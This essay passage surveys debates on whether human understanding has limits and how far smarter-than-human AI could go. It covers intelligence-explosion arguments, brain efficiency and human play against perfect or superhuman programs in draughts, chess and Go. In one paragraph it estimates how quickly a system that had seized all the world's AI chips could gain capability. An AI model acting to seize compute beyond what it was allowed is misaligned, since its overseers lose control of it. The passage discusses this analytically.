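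Boudry and colleagues also object that philosophers who argue for mysteries ask what a single brain can understand without help, while scientists work with instruments, mathematics, computers and each other. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can photograph it, so nobody says that they are closed to it.

To show how a judgment based on the brain alone can go wrong, they imagine alien scientists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that humans with such brains will never understand curved space-time. People today have much the same brains, and some understand curved space-time well enough to teach it. The argument from numerals uses the same reasoning over a much shorter period.

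Collaboration extends a mind's reach even further than instruments do. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof runs to well over ten thousand pages in hundreds of articles, and probably no one person has checked all of it. Boudry and colleagues would say that the mathematicians understand it collectively, as physicists understand the discovery of the Higgs boson. But collective understanding can disappear when a few people retire, which is partly why some of the group theorists have spent decades writing a shorter proof.

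Physicists also improve their grasp of difficult theories by changing the representation. They usually describe a quantum state with a wave function, which lets them use what they know about ordinary waves. They can also describe it with a Wigner function, which looks more like a table of probabilities, except that some entries can be negative. The two forms give identical predictions, so they are informationally equivalent, but they suggest different pictures and make different things easy to see. With practice, experts learn to sense that a result is wrong before calculating it.

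Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that if human understanding has a limit, progress towards it will slow gradually rather than stop suddenly, with each advance taking more people, money and time than the one before. They accept that there may one day be theories that nobody can grasp.

They also say that anyone who calls something a mystery must show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could ever show that. The demand is reasonable for McGinn, who claims to know that humans cannot solve the problem of consciousness, but it doesn't support the opposite claim, that tools will always be enough. The historical record cannot settle this either, because it contains successes only on problems that turned out to be within reach. If some questions are permanently closed to humans, they are still among the unsolved problems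 and look like the rest.

### Wolpert on the form of mathematics

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert accepts that writing, mathematics and computers have hugely enlarged the abilities humans began with, but he doubts that they have given people any new kind of ability.

Two of Wolpert's reasons come from biology. Brain tissue uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ, so natural selection should have left people with only the mental abilities that helped them survive on the savannah enough to justify the energy used. Those abilities presumably did not include understanding all of physical reality. This reasoning is plausible, but it would also have ruled out people developing quantum theory, and Wolpert asks why people can do so much more than their ancestors needed to.

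Wolpert's other biological reason is statistical. Of the billions of species that have ever lived, all except perhaps ours have lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully. He applies Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an exception after n cases without one as 1 in n + 2. With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. He admits that the argument is crude, but the problem is more serious. No other species has proved a theorem, so the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans have not either.

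Wolpert's argument about mathematics is more interesting. Every mathematical statement is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" has five), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Physicists write their theories in the same form. Human language, which people developed for talking to each other, also has this form. Wolpert asks whether it is just luck that all of reality fits a form suited to conversation, or whether people notice only the parts that fit. If they notice only those parts, their account of reality might seem complete to them even if it left much out.

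The change from Roman to positional numerals looks small from this point of view, because both are rows of signs. So are Viète's letters and Leibniz's d's. Every change of representation that helped people calculate kept this form, and nobody has ever gone beyond it.

Finite rows of signs leave some things out. The possible descriptions in any given language can be put in a single endless list, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century that no such list can include all the real numbers, the numbers with endless decimal expansions. Some real numbers therefore have no description of their own in that language. Nobody has needed these numbers individually so far, since every measurement has a limited number of digits and people can still prove theorems about all the real numbers at once. Wolpert answers this kind of reply by saying that a finite sentence about something infinite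 only refers to it, and that a different sort of mind might be able to grasp it directly.

This is where he and Deutsch disagree. If a universal computer can simulate everything physical, then finite rows of signs are enough to describe the world, and step 2 of Deutsch's argument is safe. Wolpert imagines minds with access to an *oracle*, a device that gives the right answer to a question such as whether a program will ever stop. A mind with an oracle could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. A more powerful oracle would let it solve still more, and there is no most powerful oracle. Nobody has found anything in nature that works like this. If somebody did, people could presumably use it as an instrument, but minds with a more powerful oracle could still solve problems that people could not.

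Wolpert points out that his essay is itself a series of English sentences, so by his own argument it may miss something essential. He compares humans with a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has no notion of a question. People may lack some equally basic idea, and they could not name it if they did. This makes his suggestion very hard to test, because a failure that people can describe is not the kind he has in mind and so would not support it.

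He still proposes some tests. One is to ask somebody cleverer, such as an extraterrestrial civilisation or beings that people may create. He expects these creations, either living organisms or artificial systems, within 50 to 100 years. People could easily understand a yes or no, but they would have to take a yes largely on trust, since they could not follow an explanation of what they were missing.

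## Arguments from human limits to smarter-than-human systems, 1965–2025

Wolpert's proposal to ask somebody cleverer assumes that somebody could be much cleverer than people. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, argued in 1965 that a machine could be:

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
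2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". But even if each machine could design a better one, the improvements might get smaller each time, and the series could level off not far above where it started.

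### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, concentrates on this gap. He asks how much further a system improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again.

He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. In December 1942 k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down. With k below 1, the reaction would have levelled off.

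Suppose each improvement to a system leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.9, one improvement eventually leads to a total of ten, including the first. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds more than a hundred.

Yudkowsky describes three positions. If k is well below 1, the easy discoveries run out quickly, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, artificial systems gradually speed up economic growth, as earlier technologies did. If k is far above 1, the first system that can improve itself far surpasses everyone else in capability.

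He favours the third position, and one of his reasons concerns the history of notation. Learning place value made multiplication easier for people, but it did not give them larger brains or faster neurons to look for logarithms. The same is true of farming, science and computers. An artificial system could use its gains to improve the part of itself that does the thinking, so its growth need not resemble human growth.

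He also cites evolution as some evidence against steeply falling returns, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and the problems that are hard for natural selection may differ from those that are hard for an engineer.

### Faster, more numerous or better

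In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms a smarter-than-human system could take. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

A speed superintelligence might have calculated Briggs's table of logarithms in an afternoon, and a collective one might have divided the 30,000 entries among its members. A quality superintelligence might have noticed a much shorter way to calculate them. Deutsch's view that minds differ only in speed and memory is compatible with the first two forms but not really with the third.

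The case for speed is the easiest to put into numbers. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does it like this:

1. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second.
2. Transistors can switch billions of times a second. At one billion, that is ten million switches for each firing of a neuron.
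3. Suppose it takes a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one firing.
4. A machine could then think 10,000 times faster than a person.

At that speed, a year's thinking would take 53 minutes. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, which would reduce the speedup to a few thousand times. Yudkowsky and Soares present this calculation as a lower bound on what physics allows, and they do not claim that a thousand switches would simulate a neuron. The calculation leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that needed well over a thousand switches in a row.

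A computer's speed depends on its memory as well as on how fast its transistors switch. The engineer Jacob Cannell disputes many of Yudkowsky's estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He writes that a high-end graphics chip of the kind used for AI can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but can fetch numbers from memory only about 10¹² times a second. If it used each number once, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. It can avoid this by using each number for many copies of a system at once, so present hardware is better suited to running many minds than to running one mind extremely fast.

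### How efficient brains are

Yudkowsky has also claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require, partly because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane each time it fires. Cannell thinks this claim is misleading.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. By Cannell's estimate, the brain's synapses pass on about 10¹⁴ signals a second using 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per signal. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per signal, about thirty times Landauer's minimum for a single bit. Cannell argues that this is too little for reliable computing, given how much computation each signal performs. A computer that never erased anything could avoid Landauer's limit, but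 engineers do not know how to build a practical one, and Cannell expects it would have to be larger, more fragile or made of rare materials.

The two men are partly using different standards. The brain can be far from what physics allows and still be close to the best that anyone could build from ordinary parts at the same size and with the same power supply.

A machine, however, can be larger than a brain and use more power. A computing centre that uses 10 megawatts has a million times the power that Cannell allows for the brain. Even if its chips were no more efficient than neurons, it could do as much computing as a million brains. The dispute over efficiency therefore matters for how much a smarter-than-human system would cost and how soon anyone could build it, but it does not imply a limit near the human level.

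Cannell thinks it possible but unlikely that a system could become vastly more capable within days. He estimates that training a system to human level takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that all the world's high-end AI chips together could do about 10²⁶ a day. If each further level takes ten times as many operations, then on the higher estimate a system that had seized all those chips would need about ten days to rise one level. On the lower estimate it might rise three levels in a week. He made these estimates in 2023, and there are far more chips now.

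### The air conditioner

A system might also surprise people by using facts they do not know. A tenth-century builder asked how people a thousand years later will keep their houses cool might suggest building somewhere colder, or sending a stream through the living room. If he were shown a complete drawing of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, even if he could follow every pipe and joint, because he does not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

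People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth. The argument is that if a thousand years of learning can make a plan unrecognisable, a large difference in intelligence could too. People could not then predict a smarter system's best plan, and might think it useless even after reading it.

How far this applies depends on how well people understand the subject. No system could surprise a competent player at noughts and crosses with a winning strategy. People understand chemistry well enough to know that no system will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. They understand human psychology much less well, so there is more room for surprises.

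The air conditioner example also differs from the case of the numerals because it depends on how gases behave, which somebody had to find out by experiment. Place value added no facts about the world, so a Roman could have worked it out on a wax tablet. A system that only thought harder would not arrive at the air conditioner unless it already had the necessary observations.

A patient teacher with a few demonstrations could also get the builder to see why the drawing works. He probably knows that water stays cool in a porous clay jar because some of it seeps out and evaporates. An air conditioner also cools by evaporating a liquid, then uses pressure to turn the vapour back into liquid outside the room. Even without understanding the machine, he could test it by switching it on, much as a Roman who did not understand the rows of an Arabic multiplication could check the answer, 4,032, on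 his counting board. So the example shows that people might not recognise a good plan in advance, but not that they could never understand it. The plan could still do damage before anyone understood it.

### Expertise as a store of representations

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016) uses research on experts to try to estimate how far ability could exceed the human level. Kaj Sotala published the final version in 2017, while at the Foundational Research Institute. Following the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, he treats expertise as a store of mental representations that guide what the expert notices, expects and does.

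Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He had a good representation of kitchen fires, and this one did not match it.

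When a situation is unfamiliar, experts simulate it in their heads. Klein found that these simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, which is close to the limit of four variables Halford measured. Using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, one professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised.

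Sotala then asks how much better such representations could get, and uses a forecasting tournament as evidence. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5.

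| Forecasters | Brier score | Same score as always giving the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always saying 50 per cent | 0.50 | 50 per cent |
| Other volunteers, first year | 0.37 | 57 per cent |
| Best volunteers ("superforecasters"), first year | 0.25 | 65 per cent |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81 per cent |

The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. Few of them were experts on the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on all their questions combined. Sotala infers that they cannot have considered vastly more factors than the others, so large gains in prediction need not require exponentially more work. A system that could follow many lines of inquiry at once and build explicit models with thousands of variables might improve prediction much more.

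The scores clearly show that ordinary forecasters were not at the limit, but they are weaker evidence about the best ones. A score of 0.07 is 86 per cent of the way from guessing, at 0.5, to perfect foresight, at 0, so a smarter system could gain little on questions like these and would need harder questions or longer periods to show a large advantage. The comparison between years is also rough because the questions changed. A more famous claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had secret data, has even weaker support. Sotala traces it to a newspaper columnist who quoted an unnamed participant, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

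He also argues that a ceiling exactly at the human level would be a strange coincidence. The width of the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, brains need a lot of food, and signals travel slowly along nerves. These limits on the brain are unrelated to the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful. He adds that greater ability remains useful even among very able people. In a long American study of gifted children, 7.5 per cent of those in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent later earned patents, compared with 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom quarter of that 1 per cent.

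This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at the human level, but it does not show how far above that level a ceiling might be. As Sotala accepts, returns could have been falling throughout human evolution while still outweighing the drawbacks.

### Limits on prediction

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes at length, thinks that the world limits intelligence. Deciding well requires predicting the results of one's actions, and small errors grow the further ahead one predicts. Past some point the errors make the forecast useless, and more computing power does not help.

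Growing errors can severely limit how far ahead a system can predict. Suppose, as an invented example, that the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Each extra day of forecasting at the same accuracy then requires measurements twice as precise, so a system with instruments about a thousand times as precise as anyone else's could forecast only ten days further.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that people may not be close to them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before meteorologists had a good theory, so how predictable something is depends partly on how people represent it. He also thinks an intelligent system would not need to plan everything in advance. A chess master cannot work out a whole game before the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to each position.

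His reply works for contests like chess, where a player can keep adjusting, but less well when one early decision fixes the outcome. Tetlock found that expert forecasts of political events became little better than chance three to five years ahead. The events may be unpredictable, or nobody may have a good enough theory, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Culture and tools

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, drew the opposite conclusion to Kay from much the same history. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain would achieve little on its own, and that no single mind controls the pace at which civilisation improves.

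The numerals support part of this. Florentine boys multiplied well because other people had invented the digits, made the paper and set up the schools. But a chimpanzee in the same classroom would have learned almost no arithmetic, so the brain matters too. An artificial system can also use existing human culture. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that humanity already has the books in the Library of Congress, and that they have helped people only to a limited extent. That is true of humanity as a whole, but no person has read more than a tiny fraction of them, and a system that had absorbed them all could connect ideas that no single reader has ever considered together.

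### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) gives the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then improve themselves so quickly that they soon became orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

One of Thorstad's targets is a model of Bostrom's in which a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. If design effort grows in step with the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also falls as the system gets smarter, growth is much faster. In Bostrom's example of this faster growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches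 infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of population growth, which extrapolated past trends to an infinite world population in November 2026.

He thinks the difficulty is more likely to rise, because researchers find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold.

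These figures also show that gains can be enormous even when returns are falling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, because companies kept putting in more effort. If a company could make more researchers by copying software, it could increase its effort much faster than by training people. Thorstad would reply that the copies would still need chips and electricity, and that factories and power stations take time to build.

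This leads to his argument about bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for an experiment. A researcher who thought 10,000 times as fast, the speed Yudkowsky and Soares use in their calculation, would finish the thinking in 32 seconds. The experiment would still take 10 hours, so the whole project would go only about ten times as fast.

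Sotala answers that a system could start with subjects that can be learned with little waiting. Chess players improve mostly by studying published games, and a system could learn a great deal about people from their recorded online conversations. Mathematics and programming need few experiments. This is plausible for those subjects, but a new drug still has to go through trials, and Sotala himself expects physics to need new experiments.

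Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. How much a linear gain matters depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore has a linear rise in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade.

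Thorstad makes a good case against assuming an intelligence explosion, but his arguments are mostly about speed. Even if improvement slows down, a system could become much more capable than people over several decades.

### Present performance and the ceiling

The argument from numerals is more modest than Good's. Its conclusion is only that present performance may not show what a mind can do. People draw several further conclusions from it about smarter-than-human systems, some better supported than others.

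Logarithms, Karatsuba's method and Steve Faloon's recall of 79 digits support the claim that present performance is not proof of a ceiling. In each case, an observer who took the best performance so far as the limit would have been wrong. Positional numerals also support the claim, but less strongly than the popular story suggests.

The same goes for machines, so a system's failure at a task is weak evidence about what a later version could do with the same hardware.

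Showing that one supposed limit was wrong does not show that the next one is, or that there is no ceiling. No change of notation lets anyone force a win at noughts and crosses or write a program that correctly decides, for every program, whether it stops. On some tasks, such as finding the shortest tour of 1.9 million places, a smarter system could gain almost nothing over what people have already done with computers.

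### How many better representations remain

Anyone who concludes that many large improvements are still to come needs to know how often a search for a better representation succeeds. Histories of mathematics are a poor guide to this because they describe the successes. Suppose people had tried a thousand new notations and ten had been a great help. The histories would describe those ten, and a reader might conclude that a new notation usually helps, although 99 per cent had failed.

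Multiplication gives a somewhat better sample because mathematicians have recorded the attempts to improve it. Theoretical gains continued, but their practical value fell. Logarithms changed astronomers' working lives, while Karatsuba's method helps only with very long numbers, and the method with the best theoretical bound is useless in practice. Thorstad's argument implies this pattern.

The history is also biased in the other direction, because nobody can count the representations that people have missed. Many everyday methods may have survived only because no one has seriously tried to improve them, as happened with long multiplication before Karatsuba. Better representations probably remain to be found, but the history does not show whether there are many or how much they would help.

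### Whether a smarter system would find them quickly

The history of numerals is mixed evidence on whether artificial systems would adopt new methods faster than people. Europeans were slow to adopt place value mostly because they lacked cheap paper, printed textbooks and teachers, so faster thinking would not have helped much. An artificial system could still avoid much of this delay, because once one copy had learned a method, its owners could copy the skill to all the others.

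Other delays look like failures of thought. People who had place value took centuries to use decimal fractions consistently, although this required no new equipment and might have taken a faster or better thinker only hours.

A smarter system would probably find better representations quickly in mathematics and programming, where it can test ideas quickly, and much more slowly in fields where it has to wait for real-world results. Anyone can check a new way of multiplying against the old one in minutes, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve could improve a matrix method partly because a computer scored every attempt automatically. Doctors, however, learn whether a new way of representing a disease is useful only when they see whether patients recover.

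### Whether people could follow

Some writers expect that people would be unable to understand a smarter system's methods. At first sight, positional numerals are evidence against this, because place value was a great invention and ten-year-olds learned it. If a machine outperforms people because it has a better representation, people may be able to learn that representation and at least partly catch up.

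People invented every notation in the historical record, and a notation survived only if others could learn it. A representation that required holding twenty variables in mind at once would never have been taught in schools, so the absence of such representations from the record is not evidence about whether they exist or how useful they would be to a mind that could hold them.

People could also fall behind a system even if they were able to learn all its methods. A system that thought 10,000 times as fast as a Florentine pupil would have done 20,000 years' worth of thinking during the pupil's two years at abacus school.

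## The best humans compared with perfect or stronger players, 1978–2026

Computers have worked out perfect play in draughts and some chess endings, so people can measure how far the best humans fall short of it. Nobody knows what perfect performance would look like in Go or mathematics, so people can only compare the best humans with programs that do better, and those programs may also be far from perfect.

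### Marion Tinsley's seven losses

Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, was the best draughts (checkers) player of the 20th century. According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*, he won outright every tournament he played between 1950 and 1995, and he won all nine of his world championship matches. He played many tens of thousands of games in those years and lost seven.

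Two of those losses were to Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, began developing in 1989. In 1990 it earned the right to play for the world title (Schaeffer and colleagues, *Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). In London in 1992, Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and the other 33 were draws. The first six games of a rematch in 1994 were also draws, and then Tinsley had to withdraw (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). He had cancer and died the next year.

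Schaeffer's group went on to solve checkers, showing that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They also worked forwards from the start, following lines of play until they reached one of those positions. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that this kept dozens of computers running for 18 years.

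Draughts has about 500 billion billion positions, but the proof needed only a tiny fraction of them. A proof that a player can avoid losing has to cover every move the opponent might make, but only one good reply to each. If both sides always had eight possible moves, there would be 4,096 ways to play two turns each, and a proof for one side would need only 64 of them.

Schaeffer wrote that Tinsley was "as close to perfect as is humanly possible". Losing only seven games makes him look slightly better than he was, because most human opponents would have failed to exploit a mistake. In 1992 he lost two of 39 games against Chinook, which did not yet play perfectly. He was still remarkably close to perfect for someone playing without any aid.

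Draughts players as a group had also made mistakes that went uncorrected for much longer. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters had believed for 97 years was a certain win for White, but Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

### Walter Browne's queen

In chess, a king and queen can nearly always beat a king and rook, and textbooks used to treat this as a routine win. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, computed a table of perfect play for this ending. In outline, a program builds such a table like this:

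1. List every possible arrangement of the four pieces, with either side to move.
2. Mark the positions in which the rook's side has lost the rook or is checkmated.
3. Mark every position from which the queen's side can reach a marked one in a single move.
4. Mark every position in which all the moves of the rook's side lead to marked ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing left to mark, and note the round in which each position got its mark.

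A defender with this table can always choose the move that delays the loss longest. Thompson gave the table to his chess program Belle, and Walter Browne, a several-time US champion, tried to beat the program. Under the rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had to win the rook within 50 moves. Perfect play would have won in 31 from the starting position.

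According to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*, Browne failed to win the first game and conceded a draw after 45 moves. Browne then studied the ending and played a second game from another position that was also a win in 31 moves. Rubery reports in *MARK RUBERY CHESS* that Browne captured the rook on move 50, so a grandmaster who had prepared for this ending needed about 60 per cent more moves than a perfect player. Rubery explains that the ending seems easy in tournaments because human defenders don't know how to make it difficult.

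In other endings, experts did not even know who should win. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a knight seemed to hold out against two bishops, and for more than a century chess books called the ending a draw. In 1983 Thompson's tables showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves. They also showed that a queen usually beats two bishops, which books had also called a draw. The world chess federation lengthened the 50-move limit for some endings but later went back to 50 for all of them.

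The wins get much longer with more pieces. A group in Moscow completed the tables for seven pieces in 2012, and they include a forced mate that takes 549 moves. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, played through an earlier record-length win and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

### Why people came closer in draughts

Part of the contrast comes from differences between the tests. Tinsley only had to avoid moves that turn a draw into a loss, and a position often has several safe moves. Browne had to make progress against the defence that delayed defeat longest, and he could waste no more than 19 moves.

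Draughts players had also been publishing analysis for well over a century, and Tinsley knew much of it. Captures are compulsory in draughts, so many lines of play are forced and a player can follow them far ahead. Hardly anyone had studied queen against rook as deeply, since nobody had met an opponent who defended it perfectly.

The third difference is how well people can divide the game into chunks. In draughts, captures break up a long line of play. In chess, two bishops can chase a knight for dozens of moves during which nothing obvious happens. A table can list the perfect move for every position in this ending, but it gives no reasons for them. A person could hardly memorise the table, and has no rule for finding the right move without it.

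Browne's second game suggests that people can close some of the gap if they find a pattern. DavidMMIX points out that the last 16 moves repeat one device, the *zugzwang*, a position in which a player would be safe if he could pass, but any move he makes worsens his position. A player who knows that device has a goal. People have not yet found such devices in the 549-move win, if it contains any.

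### Go, where only a stronger player is known

Nobody has solved Go on a full-size board, so the best players can be compared with programs but not with perfect play. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none.

Go players usually express a gap in strength as the number of extra stones the weaker side needs at the start to make the game even. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie even though he had two extra stones. Lee played a Korean program, HanDol, when he retired in 2019. With two extra stones he won one game and lost another, and he lost the only game he played without them. By a traditional rule of thumb, one stone is worth three professional ranks, so two stones are worth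 the gap between the ninth rank, which is the highest, and the third. These are only a handful of games, but they suggest that the best humans were at least two stones weaker than the programs of that time.

The programs of that time also fell short of perfect play. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

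Even a Go program far stronger than any professional can have a serious weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find mistakes in KataGo, one of the strongest programs that anyone can download. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without help from a computer during play. A perfect player would never lose this way, so KataGo's strength against professionals shows that they are below the ceiling but not how far below.

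### Professional players before and after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined whether professionals learned anything from the programs. They analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's preferred move. A smaller difference meant a better decision. For example, a player gave up three percentage points by making a move that left a 49 per cent chance of winning when the program's choice would have left 52.

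To measure novelty, they found the first move at which each game's sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in their collection. A game that first differs at move 12 is more novel than one that first differs at move 30.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Novel moves became both more common and better, so players were not just experimenting at random.

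Some of this improvement could come from memorisation, since a professional can look up what a program plays in a common opening and repeat it. Henrik Karlsson, an essayist who wrote about the research in 2023, gives an estimate that about 40 per cent of the gain came from moves players could have memorised from a program. By the same estimate, the other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than the moves players used to make.

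This split cannot show how much players understood, because someone who plays the program's move may know exactly why it is good, and someone who plays a different move may be applying a rule of thumb learned from the program. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and found that players improved most early in the game and agreed more often with the program's suggestions. Memorised openings could explain this, but so could real learning, because players had been least sure what to do in the early game.

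Karlsson also noticed that the improvement began about a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee, around the time the free program Leela Zero came out. Until then, professionals had seen AlphaGo's games but could not use it to analyze their own positions. If access to Leela Zero explains the timing, they learned much more from analyzing positions with a program than from studying AlphaGo's games. But the evidence compares play before and after, and other things also changed in those years, such as how much professionals trained online.

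### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have, and then teach them to human players. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

AlphaZero converts each position into a long list of numbers before it evaluates it. The method was roughly this:

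1. For a given position, take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and some lines that it considered and rejected.
2. Find a weighted combination of the numbers that is consistently higher along the preferred line than along the others. This combination is a candidate concept.
3. Test whether it can be taught. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept is strong, and keep the concept only if that version then chooses better moves in new positions of the same kind.
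4. Test whether it is new. Keep it only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games describe it better than patterns from human games do.

The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved some puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

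All four grandmasters did better at the end than at the beginning, by anywhere from a few percentage points to around forty. But each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles per player, so one more correct answer raised a score by six to eight points. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved the same number of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, from an easier last set of puzzles, or from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. The researchers called the study preliminary.

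The players saw only positions and moves, with no names or explanations for the concepts. If they did pick up the concepts, they learned part of a machine's representation from examples. This is some evidence that people can follow a smarter mind, at least in a game that these players had studied all their lives. However, the third step favoured concepts that are easy to pass on, because it removed any that a weaker copy of AlphaZero could not learn.

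### Sixty-eight problems of Paul Erdős

Mathematicians had no comparable opponent until 2026. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. At the request of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI, Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test built from them. Each program had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

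Four of the five programs solved none of the problems, and the fifth, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two. With further attempts and larger budgets it reached five, at a total cost that Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts at more than 220,000 dollars.

Requiring the proof in Lean makes the test harder. OpenAI had announced in May that a model had refuted a different conjecture of Erdős, about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the ordinary one could cite. A program might therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems but score nothing because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

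Bloom has written short accounts of the five solutions:

| Problem | What the program proved | Kind of argument | Can people follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
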